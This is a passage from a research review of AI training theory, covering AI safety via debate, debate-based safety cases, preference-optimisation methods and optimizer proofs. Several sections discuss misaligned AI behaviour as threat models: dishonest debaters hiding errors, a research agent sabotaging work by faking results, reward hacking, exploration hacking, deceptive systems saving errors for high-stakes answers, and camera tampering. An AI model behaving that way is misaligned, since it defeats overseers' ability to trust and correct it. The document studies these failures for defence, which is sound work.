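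*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes experiments in which people took both roles and debated physics questions. The researchers found remedies for several dishonest tactics. For example, they dealt with ambiguous statements by letting a debater question a copy of the opponent that did not know how the debate had continued. They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, which are long arguments that both debaters know contain a mistake neither can find.

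Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a very large non-prime number whose factors are extremely hard to find. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater can run a quick test that proves the number isn't prime, so one of the two claims must be false. But a debater who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. The dishonest debater can likewise say that some step in the honest proof must be wrong without knowing which. In both cases the judge sees a long argument and an opponent who can't identify a mistake.

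Barnes and Christiano doubted that this trick would fool a judge. They were more worried about the physics debates, where dishonest debaters could build arguments of this kind that looked much like honest ones. They concluded that if the honest debater has limited computing power, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that this debater has the resources to verify.

### Doubly-efficient debate

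*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates that an honest debater can win in polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. In the simplest version, one debater writes out every step of its reasoning, the other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the argument has a million steps, the honest debater may have to go through all of them, but the number of human judgments doesn't grow with the argument's length.

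People don't always agree, so another version treats human judgment as probabilistic. Suppose a model reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn. It excludes one study and estimates that 75 percent of people would see a clear flaw in it. If the other model objects, human raters examine only that study, and the first model wins if the share who see a flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

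Small errors in such estimates could add up over a long task. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability shifts by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer shifts by less than some number K of points. The number of human judgments grows with K², so debate saves effort only when K is much smaller than the square root of the number of steps.

The number of human judgments the paper's protocol needs doesn't grow, but it can still be enormous. With K at 1, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million samples, because the protocol has to detect errors as small as 1 in 600. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer-checked proof, which uses different constants.

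The theorem also requires that the debaters predict human judgments very accurately and that people be able, at least in principle, to check the whole argument step by step. Writing out the whole argument prevents obfuscation, but it gives up the main efficiency of the original proposal, in which debaters would explore only a small part of a huge argument. A model defending a large piece of software, for example, would have to document every part of the code.

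### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) tried to recover that saving. Alice, the prover, breaks her answer into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, only gives probabilities for the claims and does not have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim, and in the last round human judgment shows whether she was right. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, but loses if she gets the direction wrong.

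Suppose Alice's argument depends on ten claims being true, but exactly one is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that one claim is false and gives each a 90 percent chance of being true. His estimates imply that the argument fails, although each claim looks likely on its own. If Alice picks a claim and says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten. Her average gain is zero, so she can no longer benefit from hiding the mistake.

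But a dishonest Bob could give the same estimates when all ten claims are true. He would be wrong by only 10 points on each claim but completely wrong about the conclusion, so Alice would earn little by exposing him. The theorem therefore requires arguments in which small errors in the claims don't cause a large error in the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has at most an ε probability of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρ · ε probability of being wrong.

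If a conclusion needs all of 12 claims to be true, ρ is 12. If it says instead that most of 12 studies support a drug, and 8 of them do, then ρ is 4, because two of those 8 studies have to be wrong before the majority disappears. The theorem compares Alice's average payoff in two situations, where d is the number of levels in the breakdown:

honest Alice with a stable argument: at least 1 / ρ^(d+1)

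any Alice against a suitable Bob: at most (share of questions she answers correctly) / ρ^(d+1) + η

Here η is a small allowance that shrinks as Bob uses more computing power. The first result also requires that Alice can answer every smaller claim correctly. The second does not require stability, so the protocol is designed to reject true arguments that are too unstable, without rewarding false ones.

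Stability also affects how many debates training needs. With 12 claims at each of five levels, a debater who challenged claims at random would need about 250,000 debates to catch a single mistake. If ρ is 4, training gets a useful signal after on the order of 1,000 debates. But the computing power allowed in the proof grows as 2^(3q), where q is the number of claims per level, and this factor alone is about 69 billion for 12 claims. The bound is therefore practical only for small q, while the savings in debates come from arguments with ρ much smaller than q. A real estimator might need far less computing power than the proof allows.

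The first version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Three of the paper's authors found and corrected the mistake, and the July 2026 version uses the corrected definition. The mistake mattered more than the harmless errors in the Zephyr and ORPO papers, because the theorem is the main reason to use debate.

### Experiments with human and model judges

The experiments use much simpler debates than the theorems describe. Most compare debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains that earlier studies found clear benefits when debaters could quote from a text that the judge couldn't see. The benefits were weaker when the judge could read the text too, so part of the improvement came from finding evidence rather than better checking.

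*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test with people. In five experiments, 507 people judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to start with a mistaken belief about the general topic. After reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, judges chose the true statement 57.6 percent of the time, up from 41.3 percent. With consultancy, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

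Debate helped these judges, but 57.6 percent accuracy is still a poor basis for training a model, since guessing would have been right half the time. A weighted vote among several judges did better, with accuracy rising from 45.8 to 65.3 percent. The paper also reports that the benefit extended to related questions, but that increase, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant.

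Results with model judges were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from about 85 to 90 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Elasky and colleagues, who offer a possible explanation for such differences, tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming problems and visual puzzles. One debater proposed a solution and a challenger agreed or disagreed with it. On a score that averages how well the judge identifies right and wrong solutions, debate beat consultancy by 7 to 16 points for three pairs and made no clear difference for the other two.

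Debate helped when the challenger was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the challenger's points instead of just summarising them. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs. One critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. If that holds during training too, developers could get much of debate's practical value from a simpler method that the theorems don't cover.

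### What debate adds to training

The experiments so far used finished models as debaters. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) instead used debate to train a model comparable to Gemini 2.5 Flash on maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the model being trained wrote a solution, and its reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that accepted the solution. In the debate version, the same model also played a challenger that criticised the solution before the judge saw it, and the challenger's reward was the share of verdicts that rejected the solution.

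| Training signal | Highest accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with debate | 74.7% |
| Checking against the correct answers | 77.3% |

The two-point difference at the peak is small, but the baseline policy then learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak for many more steps. This stability matters more than the difference at the peak, because a developer without correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

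Getting debate to work took extra engineering. At first the challenger wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which also kept the challenger from explaining complicated mistakes. They cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the policy to solve problems. Both slowed debate's progress to its peak. Debate required no additional trained network, but it added a second round of the slow token-by-token generation that DPO avoids.

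When a program can check answers, using it is simpler and more accurate than debate, so debate is useful mainly for tasks that no program can check. Kenton and colleagues give summarizing long documents and open-ended research as examples.

The Google DeepMind study presents its results as evidence that debate training is feasible and doesn't claim that any released Gemini model used it. The training methods reported for the released models described earlier don't include debate either. This report has no documented case of a developer using debate in production, although companies disclose too little to rule it out. The study appeared only in August 2026, so others have had little time to follow it.

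### Safety cases as the intended use

Defenders of this research can argue that they want debate for a future safety case, so present use is the wrong test. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argues that developers of the most capable AI systems should likewise be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

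Benchmark scores alone can't support such an argument if the system works on problems whose answers nobody can check. The developer needs some reason to think that good behaviour on checked problems carries over to the unchecked ones, and a theorem could supply part of it.

Buhl (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, work from the UK AI Security Institute, outlines what a full argument might look like. The system is an AI agent doing research inside an AI company, and the danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by faking results. The company would train it through debate, with assurances that training explores enough of its possible behaviour, and continue training after deployment. The argument has four parts:

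| Claim in the safety case | Support available so far |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Training experiments, mainly on problems with known answers |
| Being good at debate means that the agent is mostly honest | Theorems, under the assumptions described above |
| The agent won't become much less honest after deployment | A proposal to continue training |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | Depends on the work that the company gives the agent |

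The theorems bear mainly on the second claim. Elasky and colleagues say their experiment tests only a narrower requirement, that debate gives a weak judge a more accurate signal. Brown-Cohen and colleagues likewise write that the safety case still has many gaps. The sketch is a research plan, not yet an argument a developer could use to justify deployment.

This defence is reasonable for the theorems, since DPO and GRPO were never meant to justify trusting a system that people can't check. It is weaker for debate as a training method. According to Elasky and colleagues, developers already rely heavily on human experts and model judges to train models on tasks that programs can't check. Developers could use debate for those tasks now, so if they still ignore it after more experiments succeed, that would be evidence against its practical value.

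### Whether the guarantees could apply to trained networks

The earlier cases give reasons to doubt that debate's guarantees will ever apply to real systems. DPO's equivalence depended on conditions that real training didn't meet, and TRPO's theorem didn't even cover the algorithm in the same paper. Debate's guarantees depend on assumptions about the judge, the arguments and the training process, and each of these could fail.

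The judge may be the weakest point. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that changing only how one side presented its case moved people's verdicts by 8.6 percentage points on average. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that the formal results treat the verifier as an efficient algorithm, but a person may carry out a check incorrectly. The 2023 theorem allows for random disagreement among judges, but mistakes that most people share remain an open problem.

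Another gap is that, as with DPO, the 2025 theorem describes a good solution without showing that training will find it. To show that a suitable Bob exists, the proof describes a procedure that would construct him, but nobody can run it because each step needs the correct answers, which would take exponential computing power to find. The guarantee that Alice will usually answer correctly also assumes that training reaches a particular equilibrium, in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can.

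Supporters can reply that prover-estimator debate keeps Alice from gaining by dishonesty even if the assumption about stable arguments fails. Developers would then lose useful answers but wouldn't reward false ones. They could also detect the problem by measuring Alice's average payoff, which the theorem implies should fall below a known level if training reaches the equilibrium but she can't support her answers with stable arguments. DPO offers no comparable warning, since its training loss did not predict the quality of a policy's responses.

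The reply addresses unstable arguments but not a judge who is consistently wrong. The payoff in the last round comes from human judgment, so if most people share a mistake, Alice can get a high payoff for a false answer and the measurement will look normal. A developer would need separate evidence that judges are reliable on the narrow questions they are given. Researchers can collect some of this evidence now by testing judges on questions with known answers, without waiting for systems that people can't check.

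## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares the methods. An asterisk means the method came from the organisation that trained the model, or that one of the method's inventors worked on the model. "None" in the last column is weak evidence, since it means only that no training report described earlier names the method.

| Method | Derivation | Guarantee | Parts removed or added | Result against the older method | Known use in released models |
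|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributional control | Distribution that meets set targets | Form of the target | No critic; keeps sampling | More stable than PPO, met slightly fewer requirements | None |
| RRHF | None | None | No critic, reference model or sampling during training | Tied with PPO | None |
| SLiC-HF | None | None | Same as RRHF | Beat an existing PPO model, mostly through length | None |
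| DPO | RLHF objective solved for the reward | Same optimum as RLHF, under assumptions | No reward model, critic or sampling | Beat PPO at first, lost to tuned PPO | Llama 3, Olmo 3, others |
| HyPO | Coverage analysis | Repairs part of DPO's theory | Adds sampling to DPO | Beat DPO, lost to published PPO | None |
| IPO | Bounded preference objective | Single optimum without Bradley-Terry | Changes one line of DPO | Tied with DPO | Apple, Cohere* |
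| χPO | DPO's steps with a stronger penalty | Error depends on coverage of one policy | Changes one line of DPO | Tied at standard settings, better at poor ones | None |
| KTO | Prospect theory | Minor | No pairs | Close to DPO | None |
| BCO | Classifier for single responses | Upper bound on DPO's loss | No pairs | Beat DPO for one of two models | Nemotron 3, with DPO |
| ORPO | None | None | No reference model or separate first stage | Lost to DPO as a single stage | None |
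| SimPO | None | None | No reference model | Slightly better at chat, worse at maths | None |
| Length-normalised DPO | None | DPO's proof no longer applies | Adds division by length | Beat plain DPO in Apertus's tests | Tülu 3, LFM2 |
| TRPO | Lower bound on reward | Reward never falls, for an impractical version | Adds a constrained problem to each update | Beat a fixed penalty | None |
| PPO | Simplified TRPO | None | Drops the constraint | Close to TRPO with the same code details | InstructGPT*, Open-Reasoner-Zero |
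| RLOO | Baseline from other samples | Unbiased update | No critic | Beat a possibly weak PPO | Apple, with mirror descent |
| GRPO | Informal | None | No critic; more samples | No clean comparison with PPO | DeepSeek-V3*, Mellum2 |
| Dr. GRPO | True gradient of the reward | Removes two biases | Drops two divisions | Similar accuracy, shorter wrong answers | None |
| SRPO | Game with a reviser | Independent of the data source | No reward model | Beat DPO, according to Cohere | Command A* |
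| CoPG | RLHF optimum | Same optimum, given coverage | No critic | Not reported | Command A* |
| BOND | Best-of-N distribution | Limit on drift | Avoids N samples per answer | Not reported | Gemma 3* |
| QRPO | RLHF objective with ranks | Exact normalising constant | No pairs needed | Tied with DPO at 8B, better at 70B | Apertus* |
| Nash-MD | Game between two policies | Convergence, for policies stored as tables | Adds a preference model and a rival policy | No clear comparison | None |
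| Debate | Complexity theory | Honesty pays, under assumptions | Adds a challenger and more sampling | Two points above the judge alone, and steadier | None |

Seven of these methods have known users, with no caveats. DPO, IPO, BCO and RLOO came with some kind of proof, while length-normalised DPO, PPO and GRPO did not, so having a proof does not distinguish the methods that spread from the rest. None of the seven needs more networks than the method it replaced. HyPO, Nash-MD and debate, which add a network or a round of sampling, have no known users. This fits the simplicity explanation, but three cases are too few to establish a rule.

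### Testing the four explanations

Cohere's use of IPO best supports the idea that guarantees drive adoption, since IPO has a more general theorem than DPO. But IPO's first author was on the Cohere team, and that alone is enough to explain the choice.

Length-normalised DPO is the strongest evidence against the idea that developers adopt methods for their guarantees. The Tülu 3 and LFM2 teams changed DPO's loss in a way that invalidated its proof, and a team that relied on the guarantee would have had a reason not to. χPO's lack of users is weaker evidence, because it may be due to the method coming late or to few developers knowing of it.

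Tülu 2 is the best evidence that simplicity drives adoption, because its developers named simplicity as their reason for using DPO. The strongest evidence against this is that developers of leading models still use online reinforcement learning, accepting a slow sampling loop that DPO would let them avoid. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly presents DPO and its relatives as valuable for widening the range of possible designs, and does not claim that they make RLHF obsolete.

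Neither SimPO nor KTO has a known user, but this is not clear evidence against simplicity as a reason for adoption, because they are simpler than DPO only in some ways. Each removes something that DPO needs, such as the reference model in SimPO's case, but gives developers more settings to choose. *SimPER* (2025) counts two settings in SimPO's loss and three in KTO's. DPO has only β.

Online reinforcement learning is also the best support for the idea that performance determines which methods get adopted, since its advantage over DPO was largest on hard programming problems. The strongest evidence against that idea is that the Allen Institute for AI kept using DPO after its own researchers had found PPO slightly better. However, they may have expected to gain more by spending their budget on data. If so, they were still choosing the best result their budget allowed, and it is hard to tell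 whether performance or simplicity explains the choice.

The last explanation is that a derivation makes people trust a simplification. The best evidence for this comes from spring 2023, when RRHF, SLiC-HF and DPO appeared within two months and only DPO, which had a derivation, spread widely. The strongest counterexample is GRPO, which became better known than RLOO even though RLOO also drops the critic and has a cleaner justification. DeepSeek's models probably did more to make people trust GRPO than a derivation could.

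This explanation also implies that once people trust a method, a stronger theorem should do little to increase adoption, which fits IPO and χPO. But the simplicity and performance explanations imply the same thing, so those two cases are evidence against only the guarantees explanation.

### When a derivation produces the simplification

Theory and simplicity partly overlap as explanations for DPO's popularity, because DPO's derivation is what made the separate reward model unnecessary. QRPO's use of single responses likewise depends on its derivation.

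Unlike DPO, some methods offered either simplicity or a guarantee, but not both. GRPO, ORPO and SimPO simplified training without a proof, while χPO offered a proof without simplifying anything. These cases suggest that developers have little interest in a theorem by itself, but we can't tell from them how DPO would have fared if someone had published its three lines of code with no derivation. The closest case is SLiC-HF's direct version, though it used a different loss and had a problem with responses growing longer.

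Theory can do three separate things: lead someone to a method, persuade others to trust it, and give them a reason to keep it.

The evidence is strongest that theory helps researchers discover methods. Derivations led them to the losses of DPO and χPO, which they might not have found by intuition. A theory can help in this way even if it is wrong about why the method works, as may be the case with prospect theory and KTO. Theory can also contribute to a method that has no proof of its own, as TRPO's theory did to PPO.

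There is less evidence that theory persuades teams to adopt a method. The first teams to use DPO gave practical reasons, and Andrew Ng's praise for its mathematics came later. Cohere cited CoPG's guarantees, but its team included one of the method's inventors.

These cases offer almost no evidence that developers keep a method because of its theory. Developers kept using DPO after researchers showed that its equivalence to RLHF fails in real training, and several modified the loss or used data that the proof doesn't cover. Debate might be different, because its intended users could not check the system's answers and would need some other reason to trust it.

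### Other explanations for the pattern

Timing affects several of the comparisons, including those with distributional control and χPO. It can't explain why DPO was adopted more widely than RRHF, or GRPO more widely than RLOO, because the methods in each pair came out at about the same time.

The available data may also partly explain DPO's success. DPO had few users until Zephyr, which was trained on UltraFeedback. Lambert describes UltraFeedback as the first prominent dataset in which a strong model rates other models' outputs. He now recommends that most practitioners start with this kind of data and a direct alignment algorithm. Abundant preference pairs also remove the main reason to use KTO. But the data doesn't explain why DPO did better than RRHF, which could have used the same ratings.

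Released code probably helped DPO become more widely adopted than SLiC-HF, whose paper mentions no code release, but RRHF's code was public too. The inventors' reputation probably doesn't explain DPO's lead, because SLiC-HF came from Google and IPO from Google DeepMind. Reputation matters more for GRPO, which developers associate with DeepSeek's models.

The hardest problem is selection bias, since DPO was included because it became famous. When researchers publish dozens of similar losses, one may become standard largely by luck, and whatever distinguishes it will then look like the cause of its success. The failures in the table are also unusual, because they were prominent enough for later papers to discuss. A fairer test would take every method published in a given period and compare those that spread with those that didn't.

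### Adam and AMSGrad

The history of optimizers offers a cleaner test of whether users switch to a method with a better proof. An optimizer is the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. Kingma and Ba introduced Adam in 2014. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁ · m + (1 − β₁) · g

v ← β₂ · v + (1 − β₂) · g²

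weight ← weight − α · m / √v

Here α is the learning rate, and β₁ and β₂ set how slowly old gradients fade from the averages. β₁ and β₂ are unrelated to the β in the KL penalty. Dividing by √v makes the steps smaller for weights whose gradients are usually large.

Kingma and Ba also claimed to prove that Adam converges, meaning that its average loss approaches that of the best fixed weights. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019, first presented in 2018) identified a mistake in the proof. The proof assumes that α/√v never increases, but it can increase because the effect of large gradients on v fades over time.

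Their counterexample has one weight, which must stay between −1 and 1. In one version, the gradient repeats the cycle 3, −1, −1. The gradients add up to 1 per cycle, so the best value is −1. With β₁ at 0 and β₂ at 0.1, v settles into a cycle of 8.2, 1.7 and 1.1. In units of the learning rate, the large gradient moves the weight 1.05 toward −1, and the two small ones move it 0.76 and 0.97 toward 1. Adam therefore drifts to 1, the worst value.

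A β₂ of 0.1 is far lower than anyone uses, but Reddi and colleagues proved that for any fixed settings with β₁ below √β₂, including the usual ones, there is a problem on which Adam fails. With β₁ at 0.9 and β₂ at 0.99, Adam ended at the worst value when one gradient of 1,010 alternated with a hundred gradients of −10.

The corrected version of Adam, AMSGrad, divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the first example that value stays at 8.2, so each cycle moves the weight 1.05 to the left and only 0.70 to the right. The fix takes one extra line of code and one more stored number per weight. In small experiments on image classification, AMSGrad did better than Adam.

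*On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version* (Phuong and Phong, 2019) showed that AMSGrad's own proof wrongly treated settings that change over time as equal, and supplied a new proof.

*Descending through a Crowded Valley* (Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig, 2020), an independent comparison, did not confirm a general performance advantage either. It tested 15 optimizers on eight fairly small problems, in more than 50,000 runs. No newer method consistently beat Adam, and AMSGrad did poorly at its default settings. Trying several optimizers with default settings worked about as well as tuning one. Gorbatovski and colleagues later found similarly small differences among alignment losses after tuning.

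Adam is the one in use today, mostly as AdamW, which handles weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) differently. *Adam symmetry theorem* (Dereich, Do and colleagues, 2025) lists the disclosed pretraining optimizers of prominent language models. All are variants of Adam, AdamW or a newer method called Muon, and none is listed as AMSGrad. Heilman and Mohanty (2026) write in *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, despite AMSGrad's better guarantees.

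Missing code can't explain the low reported use of AMSGrad. PyTorch, a popular library for training neural networks, includes it as an option in AdamW that is off by default (*Source code for torch.optim.adamw*), so a developer can get the stronger guarantee by changing one word. Some may have done so and reported only "AdamW", but the disclosed evidence still goes against the idea that guarantees drive adoption, and more directly than the χPO case does.

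Users may have lost little by ignoring the correction. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* that Reddi and colleagues choose Adam's settings first and then build a problem on which those settings fail, whereas developers tune the settings to a problem they already have. The paper proves that, for a given problem, Adam converges at least to the neighbourhood of a point where the gradient is zero, if β₂ is high enough and β₁ is below √β₂. Based on this analysis, it also recommends raising β₂ when batches are small.

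Developers can also usually see an optimizer fail because the training loss stops falling or rises, but DPO's loss doesn't similarly reveal problems with the policy's responses. Adam's history is therefore weaker evidence about guarantees against failures that developers can't observe.

Some developers have since moved from Adam to Muon or a variant of it, though not because it has a better proof. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the developers of GLM-4.5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 did so for pretraining, and Muon is claimed to reach the same loss in about half as many steps. It is more complicated to run, since some layers still need AdamW. Heilman and Mohanty prove that Muon can fail to converge on the same kind of three-step problem where Adam fails.

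## How theorists might choose problems and judge derivations

The histories of Adam and DPO suggest that a better theorem seldom changes what developers run. Theorists who want to influence how people train models can look for derivations that make training cheaper, prove results that future systems will need, or use theory to find out why current methods fail, and each approach favours different problems.

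### Derivations that remove a component

The best argument for looking for simplifications is that it has worked. Rafailov et al. and Andrew Ng both valued DPO largely for its simplicity.

A resource-intensive part of a training system often exists to get around a quantity that nobody can compute. In the successful cases, algebra cancels that quantity or gives its exact value. The sum over all responses cancels in DPO's loss, and QRPO's use of ranks makes the same sum easy to calculate. A theorist could therefore list the parts of a current system and the resources each one uses, then look for a resource-intensive part whose output can be derived from what the system already computes. In online reinforcement learning, the obvious target is the slow generation step, which RLOO and GRPO leave in place.

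The risk of removing a part is that it may have useful effects that the derivation leaves out, as the separate reward model and the reference model both did. A theorist who removes a part should test the result against the full system, even if the two have the same optimum in theory.

### Guarantees for systems that nobody can test yet

Vanessa Kosoy, an independent researcher who works on a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, argues for developing theory that developers don't need today. In an interview with Will Petillo, she said that nobody can reliably extend trends measured on current systems without a theory that explains them. Behaviour may change abruptly outside the measured range, or developers may switch to different algorithms. Correcting a theory after each surprise may be too slow if one surprise is a catastrophe, though it is reasonable in most sciences.

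In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy adds that a proof moves doubt onto its assumptions without removing it. An informal argument can fail at any step, including steps that rely on unstated assumptions. A valid proof can fail in practice only if an assumption is false, so people know what to check. She compares this to cryptography, where a provably secure protocol doesn't help someone who uses their birthday as a password.

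Kosoy described three ways this work could affect real systems. Researchers might combine it with a future theory of deep learning, or use it to build a new kind of AI that they understand from the start. They might also prove things about a simple algorithm and design a practical one by analogy. Deep Q-learning, for example, was modelled on a simpler reinforcement learning method that has a mathematical theory. PPO shows the risk of this last route, because it kept much of TRPO's design but lost the proof.

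The alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute wants what it calls asymptotic guarantees, which are proofs that a training process will meet a specification if it has enough resources, such as training time, network capacity and good human data. The team thinks that tests on current models may provide too little evidence and that complete formal verification may be unachievable. It chooses problems by sketching a safety case, finding the claims that lack support and turning them into questions for existing fields such as complexity theory. It says that without such a sketch, researchers tend to choose problems that are theoretically appealing or easy to test, and neglect others that matter as much.

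One gap it identifies concerns rare errors. Guarantees in learning theory usually allow a small share of wrong answers and treat them as random. At an error rate of one in a thousand, a system that gives a million answers will get about 1,000 wrong. Random errors might do little damage, but a deceptive system could save its errors for the 1,000 answers that matter most. Another gap is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain behaviour during training so that training never reinforces it. Training then fails to reach the equilibrium that the theorem describes.

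Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) tries to break proposals on paper. It is dissatisfied with any algorithm if it can describe a plausible way the algorithm would eventually fail. Suppose an AI predicts what cameras will record after each possible plan, and people rate the predicted video. A plan that tampers with the cameras might get the best rating, so ARC would look for another algorithm even if no current system would do this. ARC says its approach lets researchers consider many ideas quickly but may miss methods that work because of some structure in realistic models.

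Other researchers doubt that proofs can do so much. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by a maintainer of the software-testing library Hypothesis, argues that even an AI model with a few billion parameters is far too large for existing verification tools. It also objects that a proof about behaviour in the world requires a model of the world, which someone must then show to be accurate. Its example is a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their output is safe for humans, which would take biological knowledge that nobody has. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* similarly argues that software is unlikely to obtain accurate enough models of the world, or enough data about its current state, to support strong guarantees in the near term.

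The objection about size applies to proofs about a finished network. It is weaker against UK AISI's approach and χPO, because their theorems concern the training process. The objection about world models is harder to answer. Kosoy and the speaker agree that a proof moves the problem to its assumptions, but disagree about how much that helps. It helps when the assumptions are easier to check than the original claim. For example, researchers can test human judges on questions with known answers, but they can't measure whether an arbitrary DNA sequence is harmless.

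This strategy also needs time. Kosoy told Petillo that she expected AI capable of causing extinction to be decades away. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which had funded her work, has moved towards policy because its leaders don't expect to have enough time to finish the theory. A theorist who shares their view has reason to choose problems whose solutions would be useful sooner.

### Diagnosing methods already in use

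Theory that explains a failure in a current method can be useful soon, because developers can benefit without adopting a new method. For example, Razin and colleagues' explanation of falling refusal rates under DPO led to a remedy that developers could apply just by leaving out certain training pairs.

Several research programmes seek explanations of this kind, though usually more general ones. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, which describes research the institute wants to see, asks why a model can do well on its training loss yet act unsafely in a different setting, with the aim of using the answers to control training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that alignment requires understanding how training data shapes a network's internal structure and generalisation. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* aims to develop a mathematical foundation for reward learning, including the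 reward models used in RLHF.

Kosoy's criticism of AI companies could also apply here. She says they adjust a system until a problem goes away, which works until a problem appears that they don't notice or can't fix. This criticism is strongest when nobody knows why an adjustment worked. Razin and colleagues had an explanation, and they used it to predict which pairs would do harm. But even a correct explanation may matter only while developers use the method it explains. Developers also may not care about a flaw that barely affects accuracy, like the biases in GRPO's formula.

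Kosoy wants theorists and experimenters to work more closely together, with theorists explaining experimental results and suggesting which experiments to run. She told Petillo that this hardly happened in alignment research. The main exception she gave was singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour.

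### Five questions about a derivation

The cases in the earlier sections suggest five questions to ask about a derivation before spending years on it. The table applies them to χPO, which has a strong theorem but no known use in a released model.

| Question | Why it matters | Answer for χPO |
|---|---|---|
| Which assumptions can someone check? | DPO's equivalence to RLHF needs coverage that most datasets lack | Developers can make sure that the reference model wrote both responses, but they can't calculate the best β |
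| What does the result remove? | None of the methods with known users outside their inventors' teams needed an extra network | No network or stage, but possibly some tuning |
| What does it predict that a rival doesn't? | Many comparisons tested methods where their derivations implied no clear advantage | DPO gets much worse with a small β or long training, while χPO holds up |
| How cheaply can someone test the prediction? | Researchers can run a cheap test in many settings | It takes little new code, and a one-billion-parameter model gave the predicted result |
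| Who would act on the guarantee? | A guarantee has practical value only if it changes someone's decision | Developers who can't try many settings or evaluate many checkpoints |

χPO does best on the questions about prediction and testing. Its weakest answer is the last one, because most developers can stop DPO's training early instead.

The theorem also implies that, with enough data, χPO can't make a policy much worse than its starting point, and an experiment testing this might matter to more people. In Razin and colleagues' safety experiment, DPO made the model refuse far less often than it did before training. The model had written both responses in each pair, so the data met one of χPO's most often violated conditions. Running χPO on the same pairs would take little compute. If the refusal rate stayed near its starting point, developers would have a visible reason to switch.

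χPO could also fail this test without contradicting the theorem. Labels that always favour refusal over compliance don't fit a Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and the dataset may be much too small for the bound to mean anything. Even so, a theorist would probably learn more about χPO's practical value from this experiment than from a tighter version of the bound.

### Whether adoption measures safety value

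All of this treats use by developers as a sign of success, but a method can spread because it makes training cheaper without making any model safer. Zephyr is one of the best-known cases of DPO's adoption, and its developers had not considered safety. A count of released models would rank DPO far above any theorem about debate, regardless of how much either had contributed to safety.

A result that no developer uses can still change what researchers work on. Barnes and Christiano's finding about obfuscated arguments showed that the original debate proposal was inadequate, and it led to two new kinds of debate, even though it was not a method anyone could adopt. Proofs that an approach is too inefficient can have a similar effect. *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes avoiding any approach that is already inefficient with ideal, capable agents, since real agents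 may malfunction or refuse to cooperate. If researchers follow this principle, such a proof can keep them from building a system that would never have worked at scale.

Training that takes less compute can help safety research too. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent ways to reduce harmful behaviour in small models, with about 30 minutes of training for each attempt. Against power-seeking behaviour, 95 percent of the agents' methods used preference optimization, mostly DPO. A method with four networks and a sampling loop would have been much harder to fit into 30 minutes.

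The best reply to the objection is that unused work gets little testing. Many groups examined DPO because it was widely used, and within about a year they had found several problems. χPO has had little such testing. Nobody can tell whether an unused guarantee would hold up under the same testing, which is a good reason to be cautious about relying on it.

Heavy use tests a method more thoroughly than it tests its proof. Adam was widely used for years before Reddi and colleagues reported the mistake in its proof, but users would have noticed a bad optimizer much sooner.

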